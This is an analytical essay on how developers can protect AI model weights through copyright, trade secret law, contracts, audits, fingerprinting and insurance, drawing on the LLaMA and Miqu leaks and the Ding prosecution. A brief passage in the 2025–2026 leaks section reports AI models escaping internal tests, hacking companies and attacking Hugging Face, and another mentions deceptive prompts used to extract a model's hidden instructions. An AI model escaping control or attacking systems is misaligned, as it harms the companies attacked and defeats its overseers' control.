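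*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) accepts that risk. It treats weights as a compressed form of the training data and argues that a separate right protecting investment in databases could cover them. That right exists in Europe, but the United States has no equivalent.

The developer has a better claim to copyright in the software that runs the model, because people wrote it. But the startup doesn't need that software, since many free programs can load and run weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls the source code of a modern language model "often unremarkable".

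In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights and considered protection unlikely. Even if the developer won, it could probably get no more than $150,000 in statutory damages.

American law also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps a developer that releases its weights openly, because users have no lock to break. The bank's engineer might well have had to break encryption, so that objection wouldn't apply to him. But the developer would still have to show that the lock protected a copyrighted work, either the weights themselves or its software.

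### Meta's takedown requests

Meta tried using copyright against a leak in 2023. It had started taking requests from researchers for access to LLaMA, its new language model. About a week later, on March 3, a link to download the whole model appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to a Verge report mirrored on thevergetoday.

Meta sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to unofficial repositories hosting LLaMA. This law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove a file without first going to court. The website usually complies, because doing so protects it from liability for its users' infringement. But Henderson and Lemley report that LLaMA kept spreading and that some of the people accused began to contest the requests, and Meta eventually gave up.

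When a user contests a takedown, the website can generally restore the file unless the copyright owner sues. To keep the file down, Meta would then have had to persuade a judge that it owned a copyright in LLaMA's weights. If it had lost, other websites could have ignored later requests from Meta and other developers. Meta was probably better off leaving its claim untested, at least while some websites were willing to remove the file.

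### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A law firm's note on Mondaq says that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" this federal definition. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, is more cautious, saying in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets.

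Trade secret law doesn't require a human creator, so it avoids the main problem with copyright. It also suits weights better than patent law does, because a patent would make the developer publish its invention. Hrdy notes that the developer would then struggle to detect anyone using it.

Giving the bank a copy of the weights doesn't necessarily end their secrecy. According to Hrdy, courts give great deference to passwords and other security measures, and to contracts that restrict what users may do. But some courts have held that a software company loses protection for features that any user can plainly see, if it released them without a confidentiality agreement. The bank's staff see the model's answers but not its weights. A developer should have a good claim if it encrypts the file, restricts who can reach it and makes the bank promise confidentiality, and a much weaker one if it emails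 the file to dozens of customers without these precautions.

The engineer who copied the weights is clearly liable. The startup may be liable too, because the federal statute also covers people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. A company that finds a famous closed model on a file-sharing site would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know.

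But the startup has a better defense if it waits. In a 1985 ruling quoted in another law firm's note on Mondaq, a federal appeals court said that information stops being a trade secret once its owner discloses it, even by accident. If thousands of people already have the weights when the startup downloads them, it can argue that they were no longer secret. The engineer can't use this defense, because the weights were secret when he took them.

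The developer should therefore act within hours. If only a few people have downloaded the file, a court order against them might still preserve the secret. Once the file has been on public websites for a month, an order would probably be useless.

The potential damages are much larger than under copyright. A federal court can award the developer its losses, plus any further gain the defendant made from the secret. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. A developer that proves $3 million in damages could therefore win as much as $9 million:

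$3 million + 2 × $3 million = $9 million

The engineer is unlikely to have $9 million, so the developer will probably look to the bank.

### Contracts

The contract the bank signed can require it to protect the weights, report a leak and pay for any harm. To win, the developer needs to show that the bank broke one of these promises, but not that the weights are anyone's property.

The startup made no promise to the developer, and as Henderson and Lemley put it, intellectual property rights "operate against the world, but contracts don't". Courts have occasionally enforced terms attached to software against its later users, but the engineer could post the weights without any terms. Even well-meaning people often repost openly released models with the license changed or missing.

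Copyright law can also block a contract claim. Federal law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, a rule called preemption. If weights aren't copyrightable, a defendant can argue that Congress left people free to copy them and that a contract can't take that freedom away.

American courts disagree about this argument. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a software license because a contract, unlike a copyright, affects only the parties to it. In 2022, an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. The court reasoned that Genius was really trying to control copying and didn't own the copyright in the lyrics.

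A California judge, William Alsup, went further in 2024, when the social network X sued Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts. He held that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for hundreds of millions of users. But he said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A bank that negotiates for months over an on-premises model is a sophisticated party, so its promises should be much safer from preemption than the terms of a free chatbot. A promise to pay is also more likely to survive preemption than a ban on copying.

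The contract may limit what the developer can collect, because large customers often insist on a cap on their liability. If the bank pays $2 million a year and the cap equals one year's fees, the developer can recover at most $2 million from it under the contract, however far the weights spread. A developer could demand a higher cap for leaks than for other breaches, but a customer might then choose a different model.

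A contract lets the developer sue the company that had the file, which probably has the money to pay damages. The Leaflet describes careful contract drafting as the last real line of defense for weights, though that understates the value of trade secret law. Contracts were also largely untested when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024. Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on responsible use, even when people had clearly broken them.

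### The Mistral leak

In January 2024 a customer's employee did leak a model, much as in the bank example. The developer was Mistral, a French company known for releasing some of its models openly, but it had given this one to only a few customers.

VentureBeat reports that around January 28, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to them on 4chan. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good, and on one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

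The files included instructions to format prompts in the same way as for Mistral's models, so people speculated that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means shortening the numbers in its weights so that it can run on cheaper computers. Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model for publicity.

A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the leaked copy was quantized and watermarked, and came from an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained Llama 2, which Meta had released, to make that model because Mistral wanted to start working with customers quickly.

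Mensch did not name the customer or say whether the watermark had helped to identify it. He left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the person who posted the files "might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to remove them.

Someone else did ask for the model's removal in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on its Hugging Face page. They argued that leaving it up would discourage companies from contributing to the site. Most of the replies were refusals or jokes. One person promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another was already sharing it by torrent, which doesn't depend on any one website. A takedown request would have removed one copy, but users would probably have uploaded several more in response.

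No lawsuit by Mistral over the leak seems to have become public. Mistral may have settled privately with the customer, which would leave no public record. Unlike most victims of a leak, Mistral apparently knew where the leak came from and had a business relationship with the company responsible.

But a suit for theft of a trade secret would have been awkward. The customer's lawyers would have quoted Mensch's remark about distributing the model openly, and Mistral would have had to separate the value of its own training from that of Llama 2. Mistral also had little to gain, because the model was old, the leak had brought the company a lot of attention, and suing an early customer might have worried other customers. A developer that lost its best model would have much stronger reasons to sue.

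### Criminal charges and the Ding case

Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The developer can report a theft and help investigators, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

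The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how hard it can be to prove economic espionage. The stolen files described the hardware and software in the data centers where Google trains large models, including blueprints for its chips, but the case didn't involve model weights.

Ding joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Meanwhile he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files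 to his own computer.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. But on August 20 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would be helping it.

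In late 2023, months after the uploads, Ding applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's government and wrote that he would help China gain internationally competitive computing power. The timing weakens this as evidence of intent, because Business Today (2026) reports that the judge was looking for proof of his intent "during the relevant period". The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

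On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade secret thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

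By comparison, Xiang Li got 12 years for running a business from Chengdu that sold cracked industrial software to hundreds of customers. Ding seems to have achieved little with Google's secrets, so a thief who sold a leading model's weights might well get a much longer sentence than he did. Still, an engineer considering such a theft would now know that a conviction can lead to less than a year in prison, and that it can end a career at a company like Google.

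The government could punish Ding's business partners without proving espionage. On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan and the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, along with three entities connected with MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt. This could hurt a firm that raises money from American investors, but it would matter much less to a state laboratory, which sovereign immunity might also protect from a civil suit.

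### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

No leading developer seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of its closed weights in 2025 or 2026. That is weak evidence that none happened, because a developer might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

Several incidents that headlines described as leaks or thefts did not involve model weights. In March 2026, a misconfigured system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including some about an unreleased model (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*). The same month, a packaging error published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The 1985 ruling suggests that if Anthropic had accidentally published weights in the same way, it would have lost its trade secret in them, and it would have had no thief to sue.

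In April, a group of users reportedly got access to Anthropic's model Mythos by guessing where it was online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called this a leak in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, but using a model on someone else's computers doesn't give the user its weights. In July, OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use "escape" in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* for models that got out of internal tests and hacked companies, which is different from an outsider copying the weights.

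### Distillation as a test of contracts

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, which copies some of the other model's abilities without copying its weights. Developers usually complain that someone broke their terms of service, so these disputes are an early test of whether those terms are effective against foreign companies.

OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that by the end of March 2026, Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract abilities from Claude in violation of its terms. In September, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that American security agencies had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Alibaba and four others. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that summer.

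A developer that sued over distillation might well lose even against an American company. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training a competing model are the terms courts are most likely to reject. They compare these bans to Genius's attempt to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius didn't own, since AI developers generally don't own their models' answers either. A judge might also have little sympathy for a company that trained its own model on other people's websites.

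Trade secret law may offer a developer more. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, recalls asking a conference panel in 2023 whether ChatGPT could be reverse engineered, and several members laughed. Reverse engineering is normally legal, but Hrdy points out in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that courts have sometimes treated automated data scraping as an improper way to get a secret, especially when the terms of use prohibited it.

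OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, made a similar argument when it sued two competitors, Pathway Medical and Doximity. It alleged that they had used deceptive prompts to extract the hidden instructions that guide its model's answers. Doximity then bought Pathway. By late October 2025 the case against Pathway was over, but the case against Doximity continued.

An American developer suing a company in China would also have to prove who controlled the accounts and then find a court that could make the company pay. Closing the accounts is faster and cheaper, and it at least interrupts the copying, but it doesn't help a developer whose weights have leaked, because people can run the weights without an account.

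## Which weight leaks could audits and lawsuits deter?

The threat of an audit or lawsuit could stop most customers from using a model on their machines more than their license allows, and it could persuade many to guard the weights better. It would do little to stop a criminal group and almost nothing to stop a foreign intelligence agency. This gap in deterrence matters more for weights than it did for office software, because a developer may never recover from a single leak.

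### Harm that a settlement can't repay

A settlement can repay the license fees for an office's 20 extra copies of a program. If a thousand offices each make 20 extra copies, the vendor loses about a thousand times as much, so deterring any one office saves the vendor roughly the same amount.

The first leak of a model's weights does nearly all the damage, because nobody can recall a public file, so the developer gains little by preventing a second leak. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) leaves out public models because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. A thief can also use the weights cheaply. RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so, while Google had reportedly spent nearly $200 million on training Gemini Ultra.

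Some of the harm from a leak may fall on outsiders. If criminals use a leaked model to attack a hospital, the hospital's losses aren't the developer's, so the developer generally can't claim them from the customer that leaked the weights. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, observe that firms may invest too little in security when a breach would hurt others more than themselves. The developer might likewise do too little about a leak, accepting a small settlement because suing would cost it more than it could collect.

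Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) examines when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. Shavell based the choice on four things: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

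Lawsuits are better suited to deterring overuse than leaks. In a case of overuse, the customer knows how many people use the model and can usually pay the missing fees, and the developer knows whom to sue. After a leak, the harm may exceed anything the customer could pay, and the developer may never learn where the file came from. In an earlier version of the paper, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Whether an installed model belongs with those activities depends on what it can do. The old model that Mistral's customer leaked, for example, would do little to justify strict rules.

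### The judgment-proof customer

Suppose that a leak would cost the developer $1 billion and that the customer can pay $50 million. However much a court awards, the customer can't bear more than a twentieth of the harm:

$50 million ÷ $1 billion = 5%

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party treats any judgment larger than its assets as if it were equal to those assets.

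The customer will then spend too little on security. Suppose that its chance of a leak is 1 percent a year, and that better security would halve the chance at a cost of $2 million a year. The better security prevents far more harm than it costs, but the customer gets very little of the benefit:

Harm prevented: 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million a year

Customer's saving: 0.5% × $50 million = $250,000 a year

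The customer may also install the model when it shouldn't. If keeping the weights on its own premises is worth an extra $1 million a year, it will install the model because its expected liability is only $500,000, even though the expected harm is $10 million. Shavell (2005) describes both problems: people with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause take up risky activities too often, and then take too little care.

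A contract could partly correct this by making the customer owe damages only if it neglected certain security measures. Adopting the measures would then remove its liability altogether, whereas if it owed damages for every leak, they would only lower its chance of having to pay. This doubles the measures' value to the customer from $250,000 to $500,000, which is still less than the $2 million they cost.

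Audits can do better because they don't have to wait for a leak, and this is the best reason to borrow them from the software industry. Suppose the developer inspects the customer every year, has a 50 percent chance of noticing that the measures are missing, and can charge $5 million when it does. Skipping the measures then costs the customer an average of $2.5 million a year, which is more than it saves. The customer can afford a $5 million charge, so its inability to pay for a leak no longer matters much.

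Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that a legal cap on liability has the same effect as a shortage of assets. Under a contract with a low cap, a bank worth $10 billion risks no more in damages than a small firm, though it may worry more about its reputation.

Dari Mattiacci adds that the effect depends on the kind of precaution. For example, reporting a leak within an hour might cut the damage from $1 billion to $300 million. But a customer that can pay only $50 million would pay all of it either way, so it has no financial reason to report quickly.

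### Who might leak or steal the weights

RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks on AI companies into five categories by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) kept these categories when it extended the study from model weights to research techniques. The budget given for each category is an upper limit for one operation.

| RAND category | People | Time | Budget |
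|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND's categories group attackers by how hard they are to keep out, not by how easily a lawsuit could deter them. Disgruntled employees are in the same category as criminal syndicates because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. But employees may be easier to deter with a lawsuit, because their employer knows their names and addresses and they have careers to lose.

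The table leaves out customers that overuse the model, because they hold the weights lawfully. Suppose a bank buys a license for 500 employees and lets 2,000 use the model. The bank meets every condition for deterrence, including that the developer can charge it more than it saved. A government customer may have less to fear, since the US Navy had to pay only 36 cents a copy.

Counting copies would also help to prevent leaks. A bank that ignores its license might put a second set of weights on a poorly protected test server, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the things attackers exploit. An auditor who found an extra copy of ordinary software would only want the license fee, but with weights, deleting the copy may matter much more than collecting the fee.

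A customer with careless security doesn't decide to leak weights, so the threat of an audit or lawsuit has to make it improve its security beforehand. Better security could stop thieves whom the developer could never sue. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, faulty settings and former employees, mainly because of the defender's own failures. They were rating threats to research techniques, but an exposed password is just as useful to someone looking for weights.

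Employees and foreign states escape liability for different reasons. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates two problems that earlier writers had treated as one: defendants who never get caught and defendants who can't pay. An employee who posts the weights may be easy to catch but can't pay for the damage. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for such people. He also suggests making employers liable for what their employees do, which works if the employer has assets at stake and can control its employees.

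Good access records would probably deter more leaks than audits or lawsuits. If only four administrators can open the weight file and the system logs each time they do, an administrator who thinks of posting it knows there will be four suspects. But records won't deter someone who sees no harm in sharing, like the "over-enthusiastic" employee in the Mistral leak, unless the employer explains the rules. They may not deter someone acting under pressure either. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing job candidates inside the target company.

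Like the counterfeiters of the 1990s, a criminal group with stolen weights is hard to find and unlikely to pay damages. The developer can threaten the group's customers instead. A solvent company that buys stolen weights to run a public service risks a trade secret suit, so the threat should shrink the market for stolen weights. It won't help if the group wants the model for its own frauds.

A foreign state could pay damages but may never get caught. According to RAND, most advanced hacking operations last for years before anyone discovers them. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred category 4 operations a year. Each operation costs up to $10 million, so stealing a model like Gemini Ultra could cost a twentieth of what it cost to train. The risk of a lawsuit adds almost nothing to that cost.

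If the state is itself the customer, the developer can at least refuse to supply the next model. That might restrain a ministry that relies on regular upgrades, but it wouldn't restrain one that wanted only a single copy to study.

### What auditors could check

A contract for installed weights could give the developer the right to inspect the access logs and the security around the model. Auditors could check for the encryption and access limits that RAND's guide to the AI life cycle recommends. The guide also calls for a central inventory of models and storage cut off from outside networks. The logs could show who opened the weights file and how much data left the machine. Checksums, short codes calculated from a file, can show whether someone has altered the weights, but not whether someone has copied them.

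These inspections would deter the customer's managers and administrators. They might also catch an outside thief, but a skilled thief may erase the evidence, so the system should send its logs to a place where nobody at the site can alter them. The contract should also specify which machines the auditors may examine, since Oracle and Mars disputed this.

The developer can make its audit policy public. In the model by Blocki and colleagues, the auditor commits openly to a strategy and the other side responds to it. A developer could promise to inspect a third of its sites each year, chosen at random, so customers would know the odds of an inspection but not the date.

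Poor audits could make companies seem more secure than they are. Mitch and colleagues report that some of the scanning tools used to check payment-card security missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies got certificates. The agency that enforces American health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had just 60, while complaints and breaches rose.

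### Fingerprints as evidence

A different fingerprint in each customer's copy could show which copy had leaked. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) made fingerprints by training a model to give sensible but unusual answers to secret questions. They added 24,576 of them to a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without significantly reducing its quality. Earlier methods could add a few hundred at most if the questions looked natural. When they added 8,192 and then trained the model further on ordinary data, over 60 percent still worked.

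Large numbers help because the developer has to assume that a question becomes useless once it has asked it. They also protect innocent companies. With the settings Nasery and colleagues used, an unmarked model has at most a one in three chance of matching any fingerprint by luck. Suppose that the developer asks 200 questions and accuses a company only if more than 100 answers match. Their formula then limits the chance of a false accusation to

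exp(−(2/200) × (100 − 200/3)²) ≈ 0.000015

or about one in 67,000. A stolen model that had kept 60 percent of its fingerprints would give about 120 matches, so the developer would still recognize it.

Customers might pool their copies to avoid detection. Nasery and colleagues simulated groups of three doing this, with 2,048 marked copies in circulation. Their method identified at least one of the three almost every time, as long as the developer had created more than 2,048 fingerprints in total.

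Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, reduced the work of marking each copy. The developer trains a set of small add-ons once, then combines them differently for each customer. The method applies to models that send each piece of text through a few of their many specialized parts. Secret phrases change which parts the model uses, and the resulting pattern encodes the customer's code.

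The researchers tested the method on five open models. When they could inspect the weights, they identified every copy among as many as 10,000 customers. With only the model's written answers, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials, and the unmarked models produced no false matches. The marked models kept about 97 percent of their accuracy on average, but one model's score on a math test fell from 67.4 to 62.7 percent. Identification became less reliable after some heavy alterations. None of the models had many more than 30 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest closed models.

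Liu and colleagues expect a developer to use both tests. The developer could first query a suspicious public service, then ask a court to make the company that runs it hand over its weights for the more reliable inspection. A state that runs stolen weights on a closed network would not face either test.

A matching code shows whose copy leaked, but not who took it or whether the customer was careless. The customer could also blame the developer, which made the copy and knows the code. Leaving the codes with an independent record keeper would weaken that defense, though it wouldn't rule out a leak by the developer's own staff.

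A developer that didn't mark its copies can look for traits the model already has. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes how to build test questions from a finished model without changing it, so the method also works after a leak. Identical copies have identical traits, so this can show whose model it is but not which customer's copy leaked. According to *iSeal* (2025), thieves may also be able to remove an embedded fingerprint, so a missing one doesn't prove a model is legitimate.

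Fingerprints should mostly deter customers, their employees, and companies that would offer a stolen model to the public, but only if they know the fingerprints exist. The watermark in Mistral's leaked copy didn't stop a customer's employee from leaking it.

### Damages, insurance and rewards

The contract could fix damages in advance, so that the developer wouldn't have to prove its losses. It might set them at $100,000 for an unrecorded copy, $5 million for missing security measures and $50 million for a leak, with a large discount if the customer reports the leak within a day. American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely loss, but the $5 million charge looks defensible, since in the earlier example the missing measures add $5 million a year to the expected harm. Agreed damages wouldn't help the developer detect breaches, but they would influence customers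 who could pay them, provided that the contract's cap on liability doesn't cover these damages.

Compulsory insurance could make a customer face the cost of the whole leak. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million a year if the chance of a leak is 1 percent, and $5 million if it is 0.5 percent. If the insurer checks the customer's security and sets the premium accordingly, a customer who can halve the risk by spending $2 million would save $5 million a year in premiums. Some customers would find the installation worth less to them than even the lower premium, and they shouldn't have the weights.

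But Shavell found that compulsory insurance makes things worse if the insurer can't observe how careful the customer is, because a fully insured customer then has no financial reason to take care. Insurance therefore depends on the same inspections as the rest of the contract. Few customers would buy this much cover voluntarily, because 95 percent of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear.

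A bond is money that the customer deposits with a third party and forfeits for breaking the contract. It can't exceed what the customer has, and it doesn't detect leaks, but the developer doesn't have to pursue the customer for the money. Bonds would be most useful with foreign companies and government agencies, if they agreed to post them. The developer could instead refuse customers whose assets fall below some minimum. Shavell objects that such a rule would also exclude firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case.

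Informants who are offered rewards could report extra copies, shared passwords and ignored security rules before anyone steals the weights. The BSA paid informants only if a case settled, but a developer should pay for a useful warning even if it recovers no money from a violator, because preventing the leak is worth more than any settlement. Rewards would worry managers at ordinary companies, where any employee might report a violation, but would be much less effective in a ministry or a criminal group.

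### How much to rely on the law

The strongest argument for relying on law is that most customers are solvent firms with a lot to lose. Banks and oil companies answer to regulators, have reputations to protect and need next year's model, and they gain nothing by publishing the weights. A developer with a few dozen such customers could inspect them all and refuse anyone it didn't trust. The makers of office software couldn't be so selective, because they sold to millions of firms.

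The best case against is that one failure is enough. Suppose that each customer has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year. With 20 customers, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 percent. With 1,000, it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

If audits halve each customer's risk, the chance of a leak falls only to 39 percent. Halving piracy would recover half of a software vendor's losses, but this developer's weights would still probably leak within two years.

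Even that may be too optimistic, because a capable thief will look for the customer with the worst security. Payment-card companies and electric utilities had a similar problem with weak links, and Mitch and colleagues describe how both industries set common security standards. Some electricity companies didn't fully follow theirs while it was voluntary, and in 2005 Congress allowed the industry body to penalize them. AI developers could agree on one standard for installed models, so that customers couldn't choose a developer for its looser security terms. But a common standard still wouldn't enable an ordinary bank to resist a category 5 operation. If a developer must keep a model from foreign states, it is safer not to install the weights at such sites.

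Elsewhere, audits and technical protection can make up for each other's weaknesses. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that liability and regulation generally work best together, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suits or be unable to pay. Encryption similarly needs audits, because someone has to check that the customer hasn't turned it off to save time.

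Technical limits can also give auditors time to notice a theft. RAND notes that the weights of leading models can take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect. If a model takes up one terabyte and its machine can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to send it over the network. Auditors who checked the traffic logs monthly would have three chances to catch the theft before it finished. A compressed copy would take less time, and a thief who carried out the disks wouldn't need the network, so the customer would also have to guard the building.

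Locks also produce evidence for a lawsuit. An employee who had to break encryption can't easily claim they thought sharing the file was allowed. And if copying the weights requires two administrators, a thief needs an accomplice, who might report the plan instead to collect the reward.
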